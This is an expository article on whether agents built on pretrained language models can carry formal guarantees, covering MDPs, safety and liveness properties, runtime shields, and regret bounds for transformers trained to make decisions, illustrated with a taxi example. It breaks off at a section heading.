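# Whether pretrained language models can offer formal guarantees in sequential decision making

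## Language models as decision makers, and what a guarantee states

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to continue text. Pretraining sets the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, by having it predict a large body of text before it is given a particular task. In sequential decision making, an agent chooses one action after another, and each choice changes the situation it faces next. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) lists software engineering, healthcare, customer service and autonomous driving as areas where agents built on LLMs already operate. Some of their actions, such as making a payment or deleting a database, are hard or impossible to reverse, so good average behavior may not be enough for the people who depend on these agents. These people would like a formal guarantee, which is a proved statement that a specific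 system has a specific property under stated assumptions.

### From predicting text to choosing actions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. The surrounding software picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. The model's text leads to an action when someone writes a prompt describing a situation and requesting a decision, and a program reads the answer and carries it out. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) gives the example of a taxi with less than 10 percent of its fuel left. The model is prompted to choose between heading for the gas station and driving on to the passenger's drop-off point. The program moves the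 taxi according to the answer and the next prompt describes the new situation, which makes the model part of a control loop.

Many different answers from a language model can mean "drive north", and some answers specify no action. Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025), in *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, therefore define the agent's policy as four components: the prompt template, the model, the settings that control how randomly it picks tokens, and a function that extracts an action from the finished text. If that function finds no valid action, a recovery rule applies, such as doing nothing or acting at random. They also point out that the usual training methods optimize sequences of tokens, whereas a plan consists of actions in some domain.

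### The decision problem

The standard mathematical model of such a loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and a reward for each such step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy maps what the agent has observed to an action, or to probabilities over actions.

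Dietterich (1999), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, describes a small MDP that researchers still use. A taxi drives on a 5-by-5 grid with four marked squares. A passenger waits at one of them and wants to go to one of them. The taxi has six actions: a move in each of four directions, a pickup and a putdown. It loses 1 point for each action and 10 for an illegal pickup or putdown, and gains 20 for a delivery. There are 25 taxi positions, 5 places where the passenger can be (the taxi is the fifth) and 4 destinations, hence 500 states. In a variant, the taxi also has a fuel tank and the grid has a filling station. Each move uses one unit of fuel, and if the tank runs dry before the delivery, the taxi loses 20 points and the trial ends. The state then includes the fuel level, so a ten-unit tank, which has eleven possible levels, gives 5,500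 states.

The horizon is the number of steps over which a decision maker is evaluated. In the taxi task, it is the length of an episode, which ends with a delivery or an empty tank. Other problems fix the number of steps T in advance or go on forever. Those that go on forever multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1, to keep the sum finite. The horizon matters for guarantees because a proof that the fuel lasts for 50 moves does not show that it lasts for 51.

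A bandit is the special case with a single state. The agent chooses among several actions with unknown average rewards, and its choice does not affect which actions are available next. For example, a taxi driver chooses which of three ranks to wait at each morning and learns only the total fares earned that day. Much of the theory of regret, the reward lost relative to a stated benchmark, starts from this case.

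Decisions are harder under partial observability, where the agent receives an observation that may leave out part of the state. For example, the taxi's fuel gauge may be broken. The latest observation is then a poor basis for a decision, but the agent can also use the history, as the driver does by counting the moves since the last fill-up. Software agents are usually in this position. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, note that the natural state of a language model agent is its whole transcript of prompts, calls and replies, which has no fixed size. They replace the transcript with a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether an irreversible call has already happened, and assume that these facts and the next action determine the probabilities of what comes next.

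### The LLM policy

For the case where the state is fully visible and the policy needs no memory, Gross and colleagues write the composite of prompt, model and parser as

π(s) = O(f(I(s))).

The encoder I turns the state s into a prompt, the model f turns the prompt into an answer, and the parser O turns the answer into an action. The random seeds are fixed, so the same prompt always yields the same answer and the policy π is an ordinary function from states to actions. Without fixed seeds, π gives each action the total probability of the answers that O turns into that action.

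The policy π includes the encoder I and the parser O as well as the model f. The encoder that Gross and colleagues use for the taxi gives the model the taxi's coordinates, the remaining fuel and the position of the gas station, but nothing about the passenger. Two states that differ only in where the passenger is therefore produce the same prompt and the same action, and improving f cannot change that. The parser also affects the policy. If it falls back on "up" whenever an answer is unreadable, then the policy chooses "up" in those states, and a proof about the taxi has to account for this. Strictly speaking, a proof about π also stops applying when anyone rewords the prompt or installs a newer model, unless the proof was general enough to cover the change.

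### The four parts of a guarantee

A guarantee has four parts: the system it covers, the property, the assumptions, and the strength with which the property holds. In a guarantee for the taxi, the system might be the policy π, with its prompt, weights, seeds and parser, driving on the grid with a ten-unit tank. The property is that the tank never becomes empty, and the assumptions are that each move uses exactly one unit and that the station is always open. The strength is that the property holds on every run. Changing any of these parts produces a different guarantee, which needs a different proof.

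The model is often only one part of the system. In *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, Gopinath (2026) argues that assurance should cover the closed loop of model, tools, users and environment, because an answer that is harmless as advice can have consequences when it directly starts a payment. In his account, a certificate establishes only the properties expressed in its specification (the formal statement of what is to hold). If the specification covers only the taxi's fuel, a proof that the taxi meets it does not show that the taxi stays off the sidewalk.

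A proof covers all cases within a given model of the environment, so it is only as good as that model's assumptions. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) applies this warning to all of its own results. A guarantee also depends on the formal object corresponding to the system actually deployed, an easily forgotten condition that *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) includes in its list of dependencies. If the taxi springs a leak and uses two units of fuel per move, it will be stranded even though the proof is still correct.

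Guarantees differ in strength. The strongest kind holds on every run, whatever the passengers want and whatever happens by chance. A probabilistic guarantee allows exceptions with a stated probability. A guarantee in expectation covers only the average over runs, so it can permit frequent failures. Take Dietterich's rewards and suppose that traffic makes fuel use uncertain. A careful policy that always refuels delivers after 18 actions and earns 20 − 18 = 2 points. A hasty policy that skips the station delivers after 12 actions and earns 8, but sometimes runs out of fuel after ten moves and ends at −30. If this happens with probability p, the hasty policy's expected reward is 8(1 − p) − 30p = 8 − 38p, which is more than 2 as long as p is below about 0.16. The hasty policy can therefore have the higher expected reward even if it runs out of fuel on one trip in seven.

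Guarantees that hold only in the limit provide even less assurance about any particular day. Dietterich recounts a classical result on Q-learning, an algorithm that learns from experience how much future reward each action brings. Its estimates converge to the true optimal values with probability 1, provided that its learning rates shrink at a suitable pace and it tries every action in every state infinitely often. In the taxi example, the second condition includes repeatedly driving away from the station on the last unit of fuel. The theorem does not limit how often the taxi runs out of fuel while it learns.

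Guarantees differ in kind, so they cannot all be ranked by strength alone. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) distinguishes a logical implication that holds for each single case from a statistical statement about a population, and argues that a strict guarantee for a narrow specification is not stronger than a statistical one for a broad specification. Participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop judged worst-case guarantees hard to obtain because the methods scale badly (*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, 2025). They thought probabilistic guarantees were more feasible for complex systems, but that these rest on assumptions about which inputs will occur and can miss rare events.

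A theorem by Baheri and Wei shows all four parts in a realistic setting. The system is any controller, including a language model, behind a filter (usually called a shield) that lets through only permitted tool calls. The property is that the agent does not enter an unsafe state within T steps. They assume that the list of yes-or-no facts makes the loop Markov, that harm is permanent, that stopping is always possible and safe, and that the environment reacts in the same way to every controller. They also need to know every result that a tool call can return, but not how likely each one is. The strength of the guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − δ over the logs from which they estimate the environment's behavior, the chance of harm during a task is at most ε. If the Markov assumption fails and the hidden history shifts the probabilities by at most η, the bound grows by at most Tη/2. Over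 20 steps, an η of 0.01 can add 0.1 to the bound on the probability of harm, which is a large increase if ε was meant to be small.

### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that something bad never happens during a run, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalizes the distinction. It treats a run as an infinite sequence of states (a run that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property P as a set of such sequences. P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring into P. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation in P.

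"The tank is never empty" is a safety property of the taxi. It is violated the moment the tank runs out, and nothing the taxi does later can undo that. "The passenger eventually reaches the destination" is a liveness property, since a delivery could still follow any number of wasted moves. This holds even if the tank is empty, because the definition covers all sequences of states, including those no real taxi could drive. Adding a deadline, as in "The passenger arrives within 40 moves", makes it a safety property, because 40 moves without a delivery are enough to refute it.

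Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. This division is useful because the two kinds of property require different proofs. A safety proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. For the taxi, one such condition is that the fuel left is greater than the number of moves to the station. A move toward the station lowers both numbers by one, so the condition stays true. If the policy makes other moves only when they also preserve the condition, the tank is never empty. A liveness proof uses a quantity that cannot fall forever, such as the number of actions left on a route to the destination, and shows that each step lowers it.

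A system can be safe without doing anything useful. A taxi that never leaves its parking space will not run out of fuel, and Baheri and Wei observe that a filter which permits only the command to halt meets every risk budget but is useless. Gopinath addresses this by bounding behavior from both sides, so that every run the system can produce must be permitted, and certain required runs must be among those it can produce. The lower bound rules out a system that refuses everything, but it guarantees only that a required outcome, such as a delivery, is possible. Guaranteeing that the delivery takes place requires a separate claim about progress, with its own assumptions.

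### Benchmark scores and safety cases

A benchmark score measures how often a system succeeded on a particular set of test cases. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, use logic to explain why such a score is not a guarantee. A Π₁ claim is a claim that every case passes some mechanical check, and a Σ₁ claim is a claim that at least one case does. A single example is enough to prove a true Σ₁ claim. The claim that a program is safe is Π₁, so when there are infinitely many cases, no finite number of passed tests can establish it, and a proof is needed.

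The taxi has 5,500 states, so checking what the policy does in every one of them gives a proof. This is the idea behind model checking, an exhaustive computation over a formal model. An agent that reads arbitrary text can face unlimited cases, so no comparable check is available. Passing every test in a sample is also less reassuring than it looks. A policy that runs out of fuel on 3 trips in 100 has about a 5 percent chance of completing 100 independent test trips without a failure. If all 100 trips succeed, the same calculation supports the guarantee "with 95 percent confidence the failure rate is below 3 percent". That guarantee requires an assumption that the score itself does not include, namely that future trips come from the same distribution as the test trips.

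A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The evidence may include a proof, test results, operating records and expert opinion. A guarantee can support a safety case but does not replace it, because someone must still judge whether all the evidence together is sufficient.

### The argument that there can be no guarantees

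Gross and colleagues remark that policies built on language models "lack formal guarantees", and many people would go further and hold that they must. The reasoning behind this view is seldom explicit. It seems to be roughly the following:

1. Training a model to predict the next token entails nothing about reward or safety.
2. The weights that result are too complex for anyone to inspect.
3. A guarantee must follow either from how the model was trained or from an inspection of its weights.
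4. Therefore a pretrained model can have no guarantees.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute for ordinary text. Dantas and colleagues write that language models produce plans by statistical pattern matching rather than by sound inference. The training objective is stronger support for the premise, because it is an average over the whole training text. If a model lowers the probability of the right answer to one taxi prompt from 0.99 to 0.01, its loss on that token rises by ln 99, about 4.6, which is negligible in an average over trillions of tokens. A model that predicts text almost perfectly may therefore drive the taxi badly. Further training on rewards helps, but it mostly delivers improvements measured in experiments. Dilkes and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters that beat one with 72 billion by 50 percent at a grid game, but they also report high variance in training and mixed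 results on tasks the model had not seen.

Premise 2 also has good support. Verification tools can prove properties of small networks, such as a well-known family that steers unmanned aircraft away from collisions. However, the workshop participants found strong bounds difficult to achieve for language models in practice, and noted that properties concerning meaning often have no analytical form that a tool could check. The more recent *AutoAssumption* (2026) similarly argues that one can prove that a decoder samples exactly from the intended distribution, but that only benchmarks are useful for assessing the quality of a model's answers, because it depends on statistics of the data that nobody fully understands.

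The problem is premise 3. Whether the taxi runs out of fuel depends on which actions π outputs in the states it reaches, and those actions can be learned or limited without changing the model's weights. The conclusion also treats the model and any system that contains it as the same thing, but the formula for π shows that they are different.

Someone who wants guarantees has three options. Developers can train a model for the desired property itself, using data or an objective to which a theorem applies, so that premise 1 no longer describes the training. Analysts can check the model's choices without changing its weights. Engineers can add a component outside the model whose proof holds regardless of what the model writes. For example, the rule engine in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) tests each proposed action against formal rules, whereas safety instructions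 in the prompt would offer no formal guarantee.

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies, from searches in May 2026, and found no system with formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's plan over a whole task. The bound by Baheri and Wei, which appeared some months later, covers a whole task of limited length, but only for kinds of harm that can be described using its list of yes-or-no facts.

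## Regret: what is proved about transformers trained to decide

Most theorems about models trained specifically to make decisions are bounds on regret, and nearly all concern the transformer, the neural network behind most current language models. A transformer turns its input into a sequence of vectors and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds to each vector a weighted sum of the earlier ones, so the output can depend on the whole input. If the input is an interaction history and the output is an action, a transformer with fixed weights can act as a learning algorithm, which is called in-context reinforcement learning.

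### Regret and its benchmarks

Suppose that a taxi driver chooses each morning between the rank at the station and the rank at the harbor, and learns in the evening how long the wait was at both. Let ℓₜ(a) be the loss of action a in round t, here the minutes of waiting, and let πₜ(a) be the probability with which the driver chooses a. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, define external regret over T rounds as

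Regret(T) = Σₜ Σₐ πₜ(a)·ℓₜ(a) − minₐ Σₜ ℓₜ(a).

This is the driver's expected total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight. Dynamic regret has a stricter benchmark, the best action of each round taken separately:

D-Regret(T) = Σₜ Σₐ πₜ(a)·ℓₜ(a) − Σₜ minₐ ℓₜ(a).

Three mornings are enough to see the difference.

| Morning | Wait at the station | Wait at the harbor | Driver's choice |
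|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | harbor |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | station |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | station |

The driver waits 6 + 8 + 1 = 15 minutes. The driver would have waited 11 minutes by always going to the station and 14 by always going to the harbor, so the external regret is 4 minutes. With the best choice each morning, the driver would have waited 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 minutes, so the dynamic regret is 9 minutes.

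An algorithm is no-regret if its external regret grows more slowly than T for every sequence of losses, including one that an adversary chooses. For example, a regret of 10√T qualifies, and it averages 0.1 per round after 10,000 rounds. The benchmark is only the best fixed action, so a no-regret algorithm will still have high losses if every action is bad. No algorithm can guarantee sublinear dynamic regret against arbitrary losses, so theorems about it assume limits on how much the losses change over time.

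Bayesian regret is an average over environments. It assumes a prior, a probability distribution from which the environment comes, and takes the expected regret over both the prior and the random events in each environment:

Bayes-Regret(T) = E_M[Regret_M(T)], where M is an environment drawn from the prior.

Here the benchmark in each environment is the action with the best average result. Suppose the station is the better rank in nine towns out of ten, and in the tenth the wait at the harbor is 5 minutes shorter on average. A driver who goes to the station on all three mornings has a regret of 0 in nine towns and 15 minutes in the tenth. The Bayesian regret is the average over the ten towns, 1.5 minutes, so it can be low even when the regret in one town is much higher.

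### Three algorithms with known regret bounds

The proofs mostly show that a trained transformer behaves like a classical algorithm, whose regret bound then carries over.

Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, starts from a prior over environments and updates it with Bayes' rule as results come in. It then draws one environment from the updated distribution (the posterior) and takes the action that would be best there. As long as the data leave doubt about which action is best, the algorithm keeps exploring by occasionally trying actions that are probably inferior.

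Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) methods take the action with the highest score, which is the action's average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as that action is tried more often. LinUCB is the version for rewards that depend linearly on known features of the actions, and UCB-VI is a version for MDPs with finitely many states.

Follow-the-perturbed-leader adds random noise to each action's total past loss and takes the action with the lowest result. Without the noise, the method can fail badly. In a standard counterexample, which Park and colleagues also use, two actions have losses of 5 and 0 in the first round, then 0 and 10, then 10 and 0, and so on, alternating. From the second round on, the action with the lower past total always has a loss of 10. Always choosing it gives a loss of 10 per round, while sticking to either action gives an average loss of about 5, so the regret grows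 by about 5 per round.

### Predicting the best action amounts to Thompson sampling

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie et al., 2023) introduced the decision-pretrained transformer. To make a training example, a program draws a task from a distribution over bandits or MDPs, generates a record D of interactions with that task, picks a state s and labels it with the optimal action a\*. The program can compute a\* because it has the task's full description, but the model receives only D and s. Training minimizes −log M(a\* | s, D), where M is the probability the model assigns to the label. At deployment the weights stay fixed and D starts empty. The surrounding software samples each action from the model's output and adds the results to D.

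Nothing in this objective rewards exploration, but exploration follows from it. The best possible prediction of the label is

P(a\* = a | s, D) = Σ_τ P(τ | D) · P(a is the optimal action in s for task τ).

Drawing an action from this distribution is the same as drawing a task τ from the posterior P(τ | D) and taking its best action, which is Thompson sampling. If, given D, the station has a 70 percent chance of being the better rank, an accurate model gives the station a probability of 0.7, and the driver tries the harbor on three mornings in ten. Software that always took the most probable action instead of sampling would send the driver to the station every morning and collect no data on the harbor.

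Lee and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that the model and Thompson sampling produce every sequence of states and actions with the same probability. In an MDP, Thompson sampling keeps one sampled task for a whole episode, so the theorem covers a variant in which the model also receives the states and actions of the current episode. The version in their experiments only approximates this variant. The proof also assumes that the actions recorded in D depended only on the observable history, and that the model's output equals the true conditional distribution for every possible D and s.

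Known results on Thompson sampling then imply that, for MDPs with S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps, the expected regret is at most of order C·H^1.5·S·√(AK), up to logarithmic factors. C is the largest ratio of a task's probability at deployment to its probability in training. If a task can occur at deployment but could not occur in training, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

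For linear bandits with d features, the bound is d√K. This holds even if the recorded interactions come from a form of Thompson sampling that ignores the linear structure and has a bound of √(AK), where A is the number of actions. With 100 actions and two features, the model's bound is five times smaller than that of the algorithm that generated its data. The bound can be smaller because the model imitates the labels and uses the recorded actions only as evidence about the task.

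### The bound for finite training data

The assumption of an exact fit does much of the work in that theorem, and no finite training set can deliver it. Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, proved a bound for finite data instead. In their setting, one algorithm collects n histories of T rounds each, and an expert labels every round with an action. If the labels are optimal actions, the method is that of Lee and colleagues and the algorithm to be imitated is Thompson sampling. If the labels are the collecting algorithm's own actions, the method is called algorithm distillation and the model imitates the collector. In both cases, training picks the weights that make the labels most probable. For rewards between −1 and 1, the resulting model satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

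|reward of the model − reward of the imitated algorithm| ≤ c·T²·√R·(√(log(N·T/δ)/n) + √ε).

Both rewards are expected totals over T rounds, averaged over the prior. The symbols on the right have the following meanings:

- c is a fixed constant whose value the theorem leaves open.
- T is the number of rounds. One factor T comes from adding up the errors of all rounds, and the other from the fact that an error in one round changes the histories, and so the rewards, of later rounds.
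- R is the distribution ratio, which measures how differently the imitated algorithm and the collector act. It is 1 if they are the same algorithm. Otherwise it can grow exponentially: if the imitated algorithm always takes one of two actions and the collector tosses a coin, R is 2^T, which is more than a million for T = 20.
- N is the covering number. It counts how many models one needs so that every model in the class is almost indistinguishable from one of them, and so measures how much the class can express.
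- δ is the probability with which the bound may fail because the training data happen to be unrepresentative.
- n is the number of training histories.
- ε measures how far realizability fails. It is zero if some setting of the weights reproduces the imitated algorithm exactly, and collecting more data does not reduce it.

The last item is demanding. With T = 100, R = 1 and c = 1, the term T²·√ε stays below 10 only if ε is less than one in a million.

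Lin and colleagues constructed weights by hand to show that ε can be small. For soft LinUCB, a slightly randomized LinUCB, the number of layers in their transformer grows like √T. The attention layers carry out accelerated gradient descent on the regression problem that LinUCB solves in every round. A similar construction approximates Thompson sampling for linear bandits. For a soft version of UCB-VI, the transformer matches the algorithm exactly with only 2H + 8 layers, but its vectors have length of order H·S²·A. In the taxi task, with 500 states, six actions and episodes of 20 steps, this is 30 million entries if the constant is 1, more than a thousand times the width of typical language models. The construction shows only that this size is sufficient, so a much smaller network may also work.

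### How much data the bound asks for

For algorithm distillation with LinUCB, Lin and colleagues bound the regret by a term of order d√T·log T, which is LinUCB's own regret, plus the imitation gap. In that gap, log N is at most of order T^3.5·d²·A³, apart from logarithmic factors. Take 100 rounds, two features and five actions, let the collector be the imitated algorithm (R = 1), assume perfect realizability (ε = 0), and set all constants and logarithms to 1. Then

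log N ≈ 100^3.5 · 2² · 5³ = 10⁷ · 500 = 5×10⁹.

For the bound to guarantee a gap of at most 10, 10⁴·√(5×10⁹/n) must be at most 10, so n must be at least 5×10¹⁵ training histories. At 100 rounds per history, the model would need 5×10¹⁷ decisions, about ten thousand times the number of tokens in a 50-trillion-token training text. Doubling the number of rounds multiplies the required n by 2^7.5, or about 180. With fewer than about 10¹³ histories, the bound is uninformative because total rewards over 100 rounds can never differ by more than 200 when each reward is between −1 and 1.

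The theorem shows that 5×10¹⁵ histories are sufficient for a transformer to imitate LinUCB, but this number comes from a worst-case analysis of a large class of models, and far fewer may be enough. The theorem also shows how each quantity affects the bound, and that the gap shrinks to zero as n grows, provided that R is finite and ε is zero. It does not certify any transformer trained on a realistic amount of data. The guarantee is also relative to the algorithm that the model imitates, so if that algorithm performs badly, more data will only make the model imitate it more closely.

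### Why imitation errors compound

The factor T² predates transformers. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010, as *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) recounts, that a copy of a deterministic expert loses at most about min(H, pH²) in total reward over H steps. Here p is the probability that the copy picks a wrong action in the states that the expert visits, and each step is worth at most 1 point. The copy makes its first mistake at any given step with probability at most p, and afterwards the taxi may be in streets where the expert never drove. The training data contain nothing about those streets, so the copy may lose everything in the remaining steps. The first mistake can happen at any of the H steps and lose up to H points, which gives the bound pH². With p = 0.01, the bound is 4 points over 20 steps, but over 100 steps it reaches 100 points, the maximum possible loss.

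Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, traced the difficulty to statistical learning's standard assumption that examples come independently from one distribution, which fails when a policy's actions determine what it observes next. In their method, the imitating policy acts, the expert gives the right action for each state the policy reaches, and a no-regret algorithm updates the policy. The loss then grows only linearly with the horizon H, as long as the expert could recover from any single wrong action with little added loss.

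Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, replied that ordinary imitation can often do just as well without an expert on call. They analyzed training with the logarithmic loss, which is also the standard loss for language models. Until their first disagreement, the copy and the expert pass through the same states with the same probabilities. The chance that they disagree at some point in an episode is therefore the same whichever of them drives, and one can estimate it from the expert's own episodes. For a deterministic expert that belongs to a finite class Π of policies, they proved a gap of at most

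8·B·log(2|Π|/δ)/n,

where B is the largest total reward in an episode and n is the number of episodes. If each step is worth up to 1, then B = H and the growth is linear. With a million candidate policies, 20 steps and δ = 0.05, about 2,800 episodes bring the gap down to 1, which is a realistic number. The policy must use the same weights at every step, as transformers do. With separate weights for each step, log |Π| itself grows with H, and the quadratic growth returns.

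This result does not cover Thompson sampling or soft LinUCB, because both choose actions at random. For random experts, the bound of Foster and colleagues is of order H·√(log |Π|/n), which is smaller than the bound of Lin and colleagues by a factor of H. Foster and colleagues also proved that the quadratic need for data is then unavoidable in the worst case, even with an interactive expert. With the whole history treated as the state and log N in place of log |Π|, the example above would still need 5×10¹¹ histories, down from 5×10¹⁵.

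### No-regret behavior from Gaussian data

The models in these theorems train on labeled decision problems. Park and colleagues asked when text prediction could have the same effect. Their Theorem 4.1 assumes that the training text describes noisy observations ℓ₁, …, ℓₜ of a hidden loss vector z, followed by the best action for z. In their example, the text gives how often someone clicked on each of three movies, then the favorite that person named in a survey. If z and the noise are both normally distributed and the model fits the data as well as possible, it acts like follow-the-perturbed-leader.

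Suppose each component of z has mean 0 and variance s², and each observation adds noise of variance v. The posterior for z then has mean (Σᵢ ℓᵢ)/(t + v/s²) and variance v/(t + v/s²). An accurate prediction of the label gives each action the probability that it has the lowest loss in a draw from this posterior. Multiplying the draw by t + v/s² turns it into the sum of past losses plus Gaussian noise of variance v·(t + v/s²), without changing which action is lowest. This is follow-the-perturbed-leader, with noise whose standard deviation grows roughly like √t. For the driver with totals of 11 and 14 minutes, if the noise has a standard deviation of 5 minutes per observation and the prior is very wide, the model would choose the station with a probability of about 0.6.

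Under the theorem, a model trained only on fixed hidden losses also has sublinear regret against an adversary, because the regret proof for follow-the-perturbed-leader makes no assumption about where the losses come from. If the losses change only by a limited amount over time, the dynamic regret is also sublinear. However, the theorem makes strong assumptions about the training text, whose labels would have to be optimal for the hidden z and not merely for the reported numbers. Park and colleagues can replace the Gaussian prior with more general ones, but they acknowledge that the assumptions may not hold for a model such as GPT-4.

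### A planner that does not explore enough

*From Words to Actions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a system in which a language model only plans. The model reads a task and issues subgoals such as "grasp the teapot", a separately trained actor carries them out, and a reporter describes the outcome in words. The planner is not told which of |Z| possible worlds it is in, where a world includes the environment and the actor's skills. The pretraining data contain subgoals from experts who did know their world. Assuming again that the model fits these data exactly, the paper proves that the planner mixes the experts' policies, weighting each by the posterior probability of its world. The paper calls this Bayesian aggregated imitation learning.

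Following such a planner blindly can go wrong. For every number of episodes T they constructed a problem with

regret ≥ 0.5·T·(1 − 1/|Z|)^T.

The last factor is the probability that T independent guesses all miss the right one of |Z| possibilities, and it applies if the planner learns nothing from wrong guesses. An expert who knows the world has no reason to run tests, so imitating experts may never produce a subgoal whose outcome distinguishes the worlds. With 100 worlds and 100 episodes, the bound is about 18, and it stays proportional to T if the number of worlds grows with the number of episodes. With ten worlds and 100 episodes, it is only about 0.001. The example rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show that planners fail in small, familiar settings.

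The remedy is to replace the model's advice with an exploration policy in a small share of episodes. Under this policy, the distributions of histories from any two worlds differ by at least η in squared Hellinger distance. The regret in every world is then at most of order H^1.5·√(T/η), up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 episodes of five steps, 100 equally likely worlds and η = 0.5, the rule of He and colleagues sets the share of exploring episodes at roughly 10 percent. They contrast their bound with the result of Lee and colleagues, which needs no added exploration but bounds only the Bayesian regret. In the driver example, that is the average regret over the ten towns, whereas the bound of He and colleagues also applies to the tenth town on its own. A simple wrapper does the exploring, so the guarantee covers the model and wrapper together.

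### Training on regret itself

Park and colleagues also proposed training a model directly on its regret, without labels. Ideally the training loss would be the largest regret over all bounded loss sequences, but this maximum is hard to compute. Their regret-loss approximates it by sampling several sequences at a time and giving most of the weight to those with the highest regret. Theorem 5.1 shows that the model minimizing this loss on m samples has worst-case regret close to that of the best model in its class, in the limit of many sequences per sample and all weight on the worst one. The difference, measured after a fixed increasing transformation, is of order √(w/m), where w is the number of model parameters. If the class contains a no-regret algorithm, enough samples will therefore produce a no-regret model, though a model with a billion parameters would need well over a billion samples.

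Theorem 5.2 does not need the limits, but it covers only a single layer of linear attention. For independent random losses that are symmetric around zero, the weights that minimize the regret-loss implement follow-the-regularized-leader, which replaces the noise in follow-the-perturbed-leader with a penalty on extreme choices. However, the decisions in this theorem are points in a ball rather than probabilities over a list of actions, and a projection after training keeps them inside the ball.

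Park and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, extended the analysis to probabilities over actions. They found weights at which the gradient of the regret-loss is zero and the network computes

πₜ = softmax(−k·Σ ℓₛ), summed over the rounds s before t,

where softmax turns numbers into probabilities proportional to their exponentials, and k is of order 1/√T. This is a known no-regret algorithm called smoothed fictitious play. With k = 0.1, the driver with totals of 11 and 14 minutes would go to the station with probability 0.57. A zero gradient means that training which arrives at these weights stays there. It does not mean that training arrives, or that no other weights are better, and Park and Ozdaglar claim neither. They did train the network from random weights three times, with three actions and 20 rounds. On average, the learned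 policies differed from the closest policy of this form in only 2.7 percent of the probability mass.

The same work adds a loss based on swap regret, which allows a separate correction for each action in hindsight:

Swap-Regret(T) = max_σ Σₜ Σₐ πₜ(a)·[ℓₜ(a) − ℓₜ(σ(a))],

where σ assigns a replacement to every action. In the table above, replacing the harbor with the station saves 4 minutes on the first morning. Replacing the station with the harbor on the other two mornings saves 9 − 8 = 1 minute, so the swap regret is 5. This notion matters when several learners play a game repeatedly. If none of them has external regret in the long run, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by committing in advance to a single action. Without swap regret it approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains even by a rule that replaces one recommended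 action with another.

The network for this loss has one attention head per action, and a final step combines the heads' outputs into one policy. It reproduces a classical algorithm by Blum and Mansour at weights where the gradient is again zero. In a weighted version of rock–paper–scissors, a player using the trained network could have gained at most 0.063 by replacing one action with another after 20 rounds, compared with 0.062 for the classical algorithm and 0.111 for random play. Park and Ozdaglar got the 0.063 figure after multiplying the learned weights by the number of actions. Without that correction, it was 0.097.

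### From what a transformer can represent to what a product does

Three claims are easily confused: that a transformer can represent a no-regret algorithm, that training finds the weights for it, and that a commercial language model has such weights. The first is well established, because Lin and colleagues wrote down the weights for several algorithms. It implies little about training, since a network that can represent LinUCB can also represent many bad algorithms.

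As for training, most of the theorems simply define the trained model as the one that fits the data best, or even perfectly. Actual training follows the gradient in small steps and may stop somewhere else. Results that follow the course of training exist only for very simple networks. One of them is in Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026), in *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*. They considered one linear attention layer that predicts Q-values, the future reward that each action brings, and used an earlier theorem on linear regression to show that an idealized form of gradient descent reaches the best weights. For two uncorrelated features of unit variance and no discounting, the policy that follows these predictions loses at most

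2T·√(C·(6/M + 18/N²))

compared with the optimal policy. M is the number of examples in the prompt, and N is their number in each training prompt. With ten steps, M = 20, N = 150 and C = 1, the bound is about 11, while the Q-values themselves have a standard deviation of only 1.4. The theorem also requires that the examples in the prompt come with their true optimal Q-values. The constant C limits how much larger the prediction errors may be in the states that the policy itself reaches, so a bounded C assumes away much of the problem that makes imitation errors compound.

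In experiments, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained language model on optimal action sequences from 3,200 versions of a task in which an agent must decide when to recharge and when to work. Over 15 steps, the fine-tuned model fell short of the optimal reward by 15 percent, compared with 43 percent for the same model without fine-tuning and 46 percent for random choices. They also tested a partially observable version (a POMDP), in which the agent gets only a noisy reading of its energy level. When the readings were correct 80 percent of the time, the fine-tuned model fell short by 10 percent and a decision-pretrained transformer by 25 percent. The proof does not apply to any of these results, because it covers neither partial observability nor a full language model.

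No theorem can be applied to commercial language models. Their developers have not published enough detail about the training data for anyone to check the premises of Theorem 4.1, and later training stages change the weights again. Park and colleagues decline to say whether current models are no-regret learners. In their experiments, GPT-4 often had sublinear regret, but on two simple loss sequences they could not rule out that its regret grew linearly.

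## Whether real language models meet the conditions of the regret theorems

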